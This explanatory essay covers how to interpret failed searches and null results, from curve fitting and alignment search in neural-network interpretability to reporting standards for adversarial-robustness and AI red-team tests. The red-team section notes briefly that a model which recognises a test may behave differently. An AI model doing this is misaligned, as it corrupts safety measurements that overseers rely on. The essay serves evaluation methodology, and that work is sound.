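If a search finds no parameter values with which a scientific model reproduces the data, the model may be wrong. But the data may also be faulty, the researcher may have excluded the right values from the search, or the optimiser (the program that runs the search) may have failed to find them. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, in which a failed prediction counts against all the assumptions behind it as a group but doesn't show which one is false. The same ambiguity arises when researchers test an idea about what a neural network computes, where a successful fit can also mislead.

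### One poor fit, four possible causes

Suppose some cells glow with a daily rhythm, and a sensor records them for ten days. Their brightness, measured from its average level, follows cos(2πt/24), where t is the time in hours. A biologist fits the model cos(2πt/P), whose only adjustable number is the period P. The objective is the average squared difference between the model and the recording. It is 0 when P is 24, and it would be 0.5 for a flat line, which represents no rhythm.

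If gradient descent starts at P = 21 and takes small steps, it settles in a local minimum at about 21.4 hours, with a score of 0.87. This is worse than the flat line, so the biologist might wrongly conclude that the cells have no regular rhythm. Only starts between about 22.4 and 25.9 hours lead to the solution. With a hundred-day recording, that range would shrink to between about 23.8 and 24.2 hours, so collecting more data can make the search harder.

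The other causes can produce a poor fit too.

| Cause | Example | Best score | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | The search starts at 21 hours | 0.87 | Restart from a wide range of periods |
| Parameter range | The biologist allows only 26 to 30 hours | 0.88 | Widen the range |
| Data | The sensor fails after five days and records only the average level | 0.25 | Compare with a second sensor |
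| Model structure | The cells stop glowing rhythmically after five days | 0.25 | Try a model in which the rhythm can stop |

When a search range is too narrow, the best value found often lies at its edge. In this example, the best period between 26 and 30 hours is about 27.3, which is not at the edge even though the range is too narrow. The last two rows have the same score because a broken sensor and cells that have stopped produce identical recordings. Fitting cannot distinguish between them, so the biologist needs another measurement.

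### Fitting data with a known answer

The optimiser is the easiest of the four to test separately. The biologist can simulate a recording from the model with P = 24 and then fit the model to it. The model generated these data, so a perfect fit exists. If the search still ends at 21.4 hours, its failure on the real recording is little evidence against the model. The simulated recording is a positive control, like the planted adversarial examples used to test attacks on image classifiers.

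One simulated recording is not enough, because a search that starts at 24 hours will succeed if the true period is 24 but fail if it is 21. The biologist should simulate recordings with many periods, including some far from the starting point.

Agreement between repeated runs is a weaker check, because thirty runs started between 20.5 and 22.3 hours would all end at 21.4 hours. If the starts are spread evenly from 15 to 35 hours, about 17% of them lead to the solution, and the chance of all thirty runs missing it is about 0.3%. A best score of 0.87 after thirty such runs would be good evidence against the model, provided the true period must lie within that range.

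### Models of a heart channel

Real data are harder to interpret, because every model of a living system is a simplification. In *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of ion-channel models*, Shuttleworth, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied a protein channel that lets potassium ions through the membrane of heart cells. Drugs that block this channel can cause dangerous heart rhythms, so drug-safety researchers need accurate models of it. But published models differ in how many shapes the channel can take and which shapes can change directly into which others.

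Shuttleworth and colleagues compared four models with 9 to 15 parameters each. They applied twelve voltage patterns to cells that carry the channel, recorded the resulting currents and fitted each model by minimising the sum of squared errors.

They took several steps to rule out faulty data. Fluoride had produced leak currents that were hard to remove in pilot experiments, so they switched to fluoride-free solutions. They repeated one voltage pattern at the start and end of each session to check that the cell still responded the same way. They also repeated the whole series after blocking the channel with a drug, and subtracted the second set of recordings from the first. This removed most of the current from anything else in the cell.

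In earlier work with simulated data, Shuttleworth and colleagues picked the correct model structure from a set of candidates and recovered its parameters accurately. With real cells, they accept that none of their models can fully reproduce the process that generates the data, so they ask which model predicts best. They fit each model to the currents recorded under one voltage pattern at a time, then use the fitted model to predict the currents under the others.

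Variation in the fitted parameter values can also help locate the fault. If a model were correct and all the cells had identical channels, every recording would give roughly the same values. The estimates varied with both the voltage pattern and the cell. Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that the models probably omit some effect that differs between recordings from different cells. They do not know how much of this effect is biological and how much comes from the equipment. An optimiser that stopped in different places could also make the estimates vary, so the variation is informative only after the optimiser has passed its own tests.

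### Testing what a neural network computes

Researchers also try to fit simple algorithms to neural networks. They may know that a network gives the right answers and want to find out whether it follows a particular series of steps to get them. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a network counts as implementing an algorithm. Its basic requirement is that changing the network's internal numbers has the same effect on the network's answers as changing the corresponding variables has on the algorithm's answers.

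The usual test is an *interchange intervention*.

1. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the numbers that are supposed to represent one variable of the algorithm.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace those numbers with the recorded ones and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

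The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the answers agree. Each test requires an *alignment*, which specifies which part of the network represents which variable. An algorithm can therefore fail because the network doesn't implement it or because the researcher chose the wrong alignment.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden units:

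h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "true".

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

All four answers are correct. The hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs in separate places, then checks whether both are 1. The obvious alignment matches the first input to h₁ and the second to h₂.

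With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the algorithm's first variable changes it from 0 to 1. The second is already 1, so the algorithm's answer becomes "true". In the network, h₁ changes from −0.34 to 0.60, and the output becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", so the prediction fails.

The alignment is at fault, because the hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees and so mixes them. Rotating it back gives two new coordinates:

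y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20° = x₁

y₂ = −h₁ sin 20° + h₂ cos 20° = x₂

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is now 0.08, which means "true", as the hypothesis predicts.

The failed test refuted the claim that h₁ alone stores the first input, but not the claim that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues call the conclusion that it does not implement the algorithm "spurious", because it depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. No optimiser was involved, and more computing time would not have helped, because the right alignment was outside the search space.

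A nearly perfect score can also hide this kind of mistake. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source, and replacing h₁ gives the predicted answer in 15 of them. A researcher who tried only a few pairs might not notice that the alignment was wrong.

### Searching for the right rotation

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to search for a suitable rotation, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The objective measures how much the network's answers after each replacement differ from those the algorithm predicts.

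The four causes of a poor fit all have counterparts here. The algorithm corresponds to the model structure. The permitted rotations, the layer and the number of coordinates given to each variable correspond to the parameter range. The pairs of inputs correspond to the data, and gradient descent is the optimiser.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four objects and answers whether the first two have the same relation as the last two. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where the objects in each pair match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither pair matches. They hypothesised that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Guessing would score about 0.5.

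| Search in the first layer (16 units) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Groups of individual units | 0.60 |
| Rotations, 1 coordinate per variable | 0.88 |
| Rotations, 2 coordinates per variable | 0.97 |
| Rotations, 8 coordinates per variable | 1.00 |

Anyone who searched only groups of individual units would have rejected an algorithm that fits perfectly under a rotation.

A low score from DAS is harder to interpret than the failure of the obvious alignment in the tiny network, because the optimiser may have missed a suitable rotation. The tiny network has only one angle to find, and any rotation between about 14 and 23 degrees passes all the tests, so trying every whole number of degrees would find several solutions. A rotation of 16 units has 120 independent angles. Geiger and colleagues also studied the language model BERT, where a rotation of 768 units has 294,528. Nobody can try all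 the combinations, so they used gradient descent and reported the best of three runs. Even if all three runs had failed, a suitable rotation could still have existed.

Researchers can test the optimiser on a problem whose answer they already know, as the biologist did. They can build a network that implements an algorithm by construction, rotate its hidden layer at random and check whether DAS finds the rotation. Even if DAS passes this test, it could still miss a rotation in a trained network, whose weights may make the search harder.

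### A hypothesis that is right for some inputs

A score between chance and perfection may mean that the algorithm is incomplete. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 to work out the truth value of "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They removed the inputs it got wrong, so that its mistakes on the task would not count against their explanation of how it worked.

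Li and colleagues then looked for the place where the model stored the final answer. One place in a middle layer had an accuracy of about 0.78. To find out why, they linked two inputs whenever replacing either input's stored numbers with the other's gave the predicted answer. They then looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked.

For most inputs in that group, "A and B" was false. The final answer then depends only on C, so numbers that track C alone match it. For the remaining inputs, "A and B" was mostly true, and the explanation failed. This pattern suggested that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "A and B", whereas the average score would have shown only that the first hypothesis was imperfect. Li and colleagues added the variable, searched again, and eventually recovered the full sequence of steps.

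### When almost any algorithm fits

If a fit can fail because the search space is too small, the obvious remedy is to allow more alignments. Rotations are only a small subset of the ways to recode a layer. A more general *alignment map* can bend and stretch the space of hidden states, as long as it can be reversed exactly.

This remedy goes too far. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, unrestricted maps can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network.

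- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can, even if the list is endless.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why this is possible. If every input has its own hidden state, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. When a replacement creates a new combination of values, the map can translate that combination into a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

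Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable, though not always true. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random starting weights, if the arithmetic is exact. The third can fail in theory, because some network designs cannot produce every output. The theorem also covers only replacements with values that some input, or a chain of earlier replacements, could produce.

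Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs, alignment maps made from reversible neural networks reached more than 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. On the trained network, rotations had done much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. This difference disappeared with the more flexible maps. The apparent evidence about where the network made its comparisons therefore depended on the choice of map.

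They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Each model read a short story in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. Only the models with at least 160 million weights learned the task, yet the alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-weight model, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

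Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only rotations may reject an algorithm that a network implements in a more complicated form, but almost every algorithm passes if they allow every map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

Even the flexible maps can fail. One algorithm for the pair-comparison task copies the first object and does the rest of the computation at the end. It scored about 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the hidden states contained the first object but the map was too small to extract it. The low score was therefore poor evidence that no alignment existed.

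### Several algorithms, several places

The ambiguity can arise with simple alignments too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three units and output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They tried every group of units as a possible location for the variables of two different algorithms. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, each in several places.

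Méloux and colleagues tried every group, so the optimiser could not have caused this result. The test itself accepts incompatible explanations, which they suggest may not matter if researchers only want to predict or control a network's behaviour. Finding the one correct account of how the network works requires a stricter test.

Later papers acknowledge similar gaps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same two models can be aligned in more than one way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

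A perfect alignment can also mislead about what a variable represents. Geiger and colleagues found coordinates in BERT that appeared, with an accuracy of 1.00, to store whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Searching within those coordinates, they could split them almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was apparently storing the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between them.

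### Does a good explanation have to predict?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and his colleagues would still say that a network implements an algorithm when the alignment is very complicated, because the alignment shows how to control the network. But they deny that every such alignment explains the network's behaviour.

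On this view, a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. An alignment that merely matches the cases already tested gives no reason to expect this.

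One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this requirement. They trained alignment maps on stories with one set of names. The maps generalised well to unseen stories with those names, but their accuracy was low on stories with different names. Whether a test of generalisation exposes a bad alignment can therefore depend on how different the new inputs are.

Restricting the maps to simple ones does not remove the problem either, although *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had suggested that it would. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and skew but not bend, can create a false match. This requires two unrelated directions in the network's hidden states, one that separates the inputs into groups and another that changes the output.

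A simple example uses two numbers. Let g be −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman. Let n control the verb, with a singular verb when n is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. A single man and a single woman both have n = −1, so the network correctly uses a singular verb for both and ignores g. A researcher now tests the absurd hypothesis that women take plural verbs, using these coordinates:

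z₁ = g

z₂ = n − g

The man has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0, while the woman has z₁ = 1. Replacing the man's z₁ with the woman's gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Converting back gives n = z₂ + z₁ = 1, so the verb becomes plural, as the hypothesis predicts. The network never used gender to choose the verb, so the connection between them comes from the coordinates.

*Parasite Features* reports the same effect in a real language model, Pythia-1b. The maps rotated the hidden state, then applied a linear map to just two coordinates. With this small addition to DAS, gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper also proves that rotations alone can produce such false matches, but under stricter conditions.

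### What a restricted search can test

A restricted search tests whether an algorithm's variables are in a particular layer, in a given number of coordinates, and in a form that the permitted maps can reveal. This is a narrower claim than "the network implements this algorithm", and a failed search does not refute even the narrower claim unless the search is complete.

A successful fit also needs a control, such as fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network. The flexible maps aligned an algorithm with untrained language models as well as with trained ones, so success in that experiment was almost no evidence that a model implemented the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran the same check on DAS and found that it could not raise accuracy above chance on small random networks, which makes its perfect score on the trained network more convincing. But accuracy rose when the random network's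 hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than its 16-number input. A rotation search can therefore be too permissive for a large network even if it is strict enough for a small one.

Another check is to remove the coordinates that the search found and see whether the network still works. *Parasite Features* did this for two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The hypothesis was that the model uses a "carry" variable, as people do when they add 27 and 64 and carry a 1 to the tens. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps found coordinates that controlled it. Replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

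When the researchers removed those coordinates, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The model's accuracy therefore seems to depend little on the coordinates the search had found, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The successful search was probably a false confirmation, but the earlier failure with rotations does not prove that the model has no carry variable. The variable could be in another layer, or in a form that neither search allowed.

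## How should a search that found nothing be reported?

A report that says only "we searched and found nothing" doesn't let readers estimate how likely the search was to find the behaviour if it existed, so they can't judge how strong the evidence is. They need to know what the researchers looked for, how they ran the search, how close they came to finding the behaviour, and whether their method could have found it. The conclusion should claim no more than this information supports.

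### What the search looked for

Readers need to know which behaviour the researchers searched for and what threshold counted as success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence for image classifiers to state a *threat model*, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, the defender could dismiss any successful attack as breaking the rules, so no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works.

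The report should also give the limits of the search space and name anything important outside it. Researchers often leave out these limits. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Researchers in that field search for good *hyperparameters*, which are settings, such as the step size, that they fix before training. Of the papers checked, 74% gave at least some of the best settings found, but only 8% gave the ranges searched and 10% gave the number of settings tried.

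The third item to report is the objective the search optimised and how it relates to the behaviour. If the two do not match exactly, as with the small two-input network, the search may have rejected a candidate that showed the behaviour. Readers then need to know whether the researchers also checked candidates for the behaviour itself.

### How the search ran

The method, its settings and its starting points determine which solutions the search could reach. Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change an attack's success rate by orders of magnitude, and they want researchers to report both the settings' values and how they chose them. The distribution of starting points matters because any limit calculated from failed runs applies only to points drawn from it.

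The number of trials in a search can reverse its conclusion. Dodge and colleagues compared how well a simple statistical model and a neural network judge the sentiment of a sentence. The simple model did better on average when each model got fewer than ten trials of random settings, but the network did better with more. A researcher who stopped at five trials could have reported that the network offered no improvement.

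The stopping rule shows whether the search ended because it converged, reached a preset number of runs or ran out of money. To check that each run was long enough, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. Attacks on standard photographs usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million.

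Researchers should account for every run, including those that crashed or did not converge. Suppose a flight simulator divides by zero whenever the aircraft flips over. A search for dangerous winds would crash whenever it tried a wind that flips the aircraft, and a researcher who dropped the crashed runs would report that no wind flipped it. Dropping whole experiments has a similar effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. A company that wants its product to look safe has an incentive to publish only the search that found nothing instead.

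### How close it came

Reporting the best value the search reached lets other researchers reuse the result. If a search for landing errors of 2 metres or more reached 1.6 metres, a researcher concerned about errors of 1.5 metres or more already knows that they can happen. The best value does not show how close the search came to a solution, because a run can remove most of the loss and still be near a local minimum that is not a solution.

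The reported value should be the best from the whole run, since a search can reach a solution and then move away from it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) uses the term "silent success" for an attack that returns an image that does not fool the classifier, although an earlier image on its path did. Checking every image on the path would have found the one that worked and shown that the behaviour was possible.

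A curve of the expected best value against the number of restarts shows whether more restarts were still helping. If four independent restarts of a minimisation end with objectives of 5, 4, 4 and 1, the expected best value from a single restart is their average, 3.5. For two restarts, it is the average of the lower values in the six possible pairs (4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 1), which is 2.5. For three restarts it is 1.75, and for all four it is 1. The curve is still falling steeply at the end, so a fifth restart might well improve on 1.

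Dodge and colleagues introduced a version of this calculation, which needs no computing beyond the original runs. Their formula allows the same run to be drawn twice, so it gives 2.75 for two restarts instead of 2.5. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula is biased towards poor results and derived an unbiased one.

Even an unbiased curve can mislead when it comes from few runs. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two text classifiers twice, each time using a different sample of 25 random trials per classifier. One classifier's curve overtook the other's in only one of the two comparisons. The researchers therefore developed *confidence bands*, which contain the whole true curve with a stated probability, such as 95%. If the score has no known limit, the band for a typical search becomes infinitely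 wide at large enough budgets, so the completed runs cannot rule out a much better result from a longer search. This is true even if the curve is flat, as with the hidden password.

### Whether the method could have found it

A second method helps only if it differs substantially from the first. Carlini and colleagues recommend using at least one attack that doesn't rely on gradients, and they see little value in adding an attack nearly identical to one already used. They also recommend combining the results image by image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images, and a second fools it on a different 40. Measured with either attack alone, robust accuracy is 60%, but the classifier resists both attacks on only 20 images.

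The success rate on positive controls is the most direct evidence about the detection probability. The experiments with planted adversarial examples showed that a published search can miss nearly every solution known to exist. Researchers should report how many solutions they planted, how many the search found and how the planted cases differ from the real one. The controls should use the same settings and budget as the main search, because a success with ten times the steps is weak evidence that the main search could have succeeded. Shihab and colleagues similarly hold that a "no evidence" result from one of their tests for leaked exam questions can be interpreted only alongside the test's measured power, its size and its validity checks.

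### Matching the words to the evidence

Each row of this table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| n runs failed | "We did not find it in n runs of this method." |
| The n runs were independent and started at random across a stated region | "With 95% confidence, this method reaches a solution from fewer than 3/n of the starts in this region." |
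| The search also found most of the planted solutions | "A solution as easy to find as the planted ones is unlikely to exist here." |
| A different method, with its own controls, also failed | "If a solution exists, both methods probably have difficulty finding it." |
| A certificate of impossibility | "No candidate in this search space shows the behaviour, under these assumptions." |

The second row uses the rule of three.

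Suppose researchers write, "Gradient attacks failed on all 500 images, so the classifier is robust to small changes." This claims too much. It would be better to write, "We attacked the classifier on 500 images, using 100 steps and ten random starts per image and changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The attack did not fool the classifier on any image. The same attack fooled a deliberately weakened copy of the classifier on 480 of them." The revision drops the claim about all small changes and adds evidence that the attack works.

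Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which researchers report that large language models "fail at clinical diagnosis" after testing one small model, GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract could instead say, "GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, did not meet our accuracy standard on these diagnostic cases." This version is only slightly longer, and a doctor reading it would not conclude that every model fails.

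### Kaur's template for AI red teams

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for red-team tests that found no harmful output. A developer would complete it once for each model and each category of harm. Several fields are for information that most reports leave out.

The *trial unit* is what counts as one attempt, which can be a prompt, a campaign of related prompts or a fresh repetition of the whole procedure. An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial requires the tester to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the method in the tester's favour is to count each prompt as a trial.

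Kaur uses Anthropic's published description of its model Claude 2 to illustrate the problem. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

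*Dependence between trials* has its own fields. The effective number of trials, 274 in the earlier example of 520 prompts in families of ten, is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, Anthropic's 1,640 responses would be worth about 547 independent ones. The template is ambiguous here. It defines n as the number of independent trials and m as the number of responses per prompt, so a developer might enter the 328 prompts as n and get 109. The formula works only if n counts the same things that m groups, and a report should say what each number counts.

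The effective number is only an approximation, so Kaur wants developers to publish the exact 95% limit for the original counts and a second limit from a statistical model that represents the dependence directly.

The *detection rates* are the procedure's success rates against unsafe models, q₁, and acceptable ones, q₀. Developers would measure q₁ on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. If the model being tested recognises the test and behaves differently, the rate measured on the reference model is too high. The value of q₀ is harder to measure, but an upper limit on it is enough for a cautious calculation. After n independent failures, the likelihood ratio is

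((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

When the question is whether a behaviour is possible at all, q₀ is zero, so the ratio for one complete search is 1 − q₁.

The *claim licensed* is the strongest statement the test supports. A clean result on 520 prompts supports a tenfold shift in the odds against a harm rate of 1%, but for a rate of one in 10,000 it supports only the upper limit from the rule of three. Kaur thinks the developer should publish that limit instead of saying the test produced no harmful outputs.

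In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents gave the information about dependence between trials needed to interpret such a result. Kaur has not yet published the full audit.

### How the checklists compare

The older checklists cover different parts of the problem because their designers had different aims. Carlini and colleagues wanted to expose weak attacks, Dodge and colleagues wanted fair comparisons between models, and Kaur wanted to measure the strength of clean results.

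| Item | Carlini and colleagues | Dodge and colleagues | Kaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour sought | yes | no | yes |
| Limits of the search space | yes | yes | in part |
| Match between objective and behaviour | yes | no | no |
| Settings of the search | yes | yes | in part |
| Budget | steps per attack | trials and running time | number of trials |
| Crashed runs | no | no | no |
| Curve against budget | yes | yes | no |
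| Second method | yes | no | in part |
| Positive control | for new attacks | no | yes, with its success rate |
| Dependence between trials | no | no | yes |

The report of a search for a single witness needs items from all three, plus a count of crashed runs. But completing a checklist does not make a search good. Carlini and colleagues call their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences, does not.

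Two newer standards cover tests of AI models more broadly. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, whose three core items are the exact model version, the scope of the claim and whether the model used reasoning. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results and automatically flags missing information. Across the more than 100,000 results it covers, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Both standards would help readers see which system a researcher tested. The core items of VERSIO-AI would not show whether the test could have detected the skill, so a null result also needs a positive control.

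### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented search.

> We searched for winds that make a simulated drone land at least 2 metres from its pad. Each candidate was a list of 20 gusts, one per second, of up to 12 metres per second in either direction. We did not test stronger gusts or faulty sensors. The objective was 2 minus the landing error in metres, so 0 or less meant failure. We ran gradient descent from 400 random starts, a number fixed in advance, with a step size of 0.05 and at most 500 steps. No run found a failure. Of the 400 runs, 391 converged (three after a crash and a rerun) and nine reached the step limit. The largest error was 1.6 metres, first reached in run 170. The largest error among 200,000 randomly sampled gust lists was 1.4 metres. The full gradient search found planted faults in 45 of 50 altered controllers. With 95% confidence, the search reaches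 a failure from at most 0.75% of starts, but failures may still exist.

A figure could add the curve of largest error against number of runs, and the published code could supply the remaining settings.

### Does this cost too much?

Most of the specimen takes almost no effort to write, because the researchers already have the settings, counts and best values in their logs. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three core items would take about two sentences. Long forms are more of a burden, and Reuel and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Reuel and colleagues therefore collect most of their own documentation automatically and accept incomplete records.

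The objection is stronger for positive controls. Running the full search on 50 altered controllers takes up to 50 times as much computing as the original. In practice it would take less, because each control search can stop as soon as it finds the planted fault. A smaller set of controls is also useful. If the search finds all of ten planted faults, its success rate on such faults is at least 74%, with 95% confidence.

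Poor reporting also wastes other researchers' time. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them. Publishing the code and the trained model would have spared them most of the rebuilding.

### When is it reasonable to act on a null result?

A null result can still guide a decision when its report says that "failures may still exist". People can act without proof by comparing the expected loss from going ahead with the expected loss from waiting. Kaur gives a rule for this. Let L be the loss from going ahead when the problem exists, divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Going ahead has the lower expected loss when the odds that the problem exists are below 1/L.

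A null result multiplies the starting odds, O, by 1 − q. Going ahead is therefore reasonable when

O(1 − q) ≤ 1/L

Suppose the drone's engineers thought before the search that there was a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that some wind within their limits would cause a failure. The search found 45 of 50 planted faults, which suggests that q is 0.9, but it could plausibly be as low as 0.8. Using the cautious value of 0.8, the null result reduces the odds to 0.05, a probability of about 4.8%.

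If a dangerous wind exists, flying now would cost an average of $200,000 more than waiting, allowing for how rarely such winds occur. If none exists, waiting would waste $20,000. L is therefore 10, and the engineers should fly if the odds that a dangerous wind exists are below 0.1, which they are. The expected cost of flying is 4.8% of $200,000, or about $9,500, while the expected cost of waiting is 95.2% of $20,000, or about $19,000.

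Suppose instead that the drone will fly over a crowd, and the loss would average $2 million. The expected cost of flying rises to about $95,000, so the engineers should wait, although the evidence is the same. The table shows the detection probability they would need in other cases.

| Probability of a problem before the search | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
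| 50% | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.989 | 0.9989 | 0.99989 |

If L is small enough, no search is necessary. For example, if the starting probability is 20% and L = 3, the odds are 0.25, which is already below one third.

High values of L require much more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that q is at least 0.96, the engineers would have to plant 74 faults and find them all, and the real faults would have to be no harder to find than the planted ones. The same rule sets the size of a red-team test. Starting from even odds with L = 100, Kaur calculates that a developer would need 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable harm rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. (The acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one in both cases.)

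When a strong enough search is impractical, the engineers can make a mistake less costly. If they move the flight from the crowd to an empty field and the average loss falls back to $200,000, their existing search is enough.
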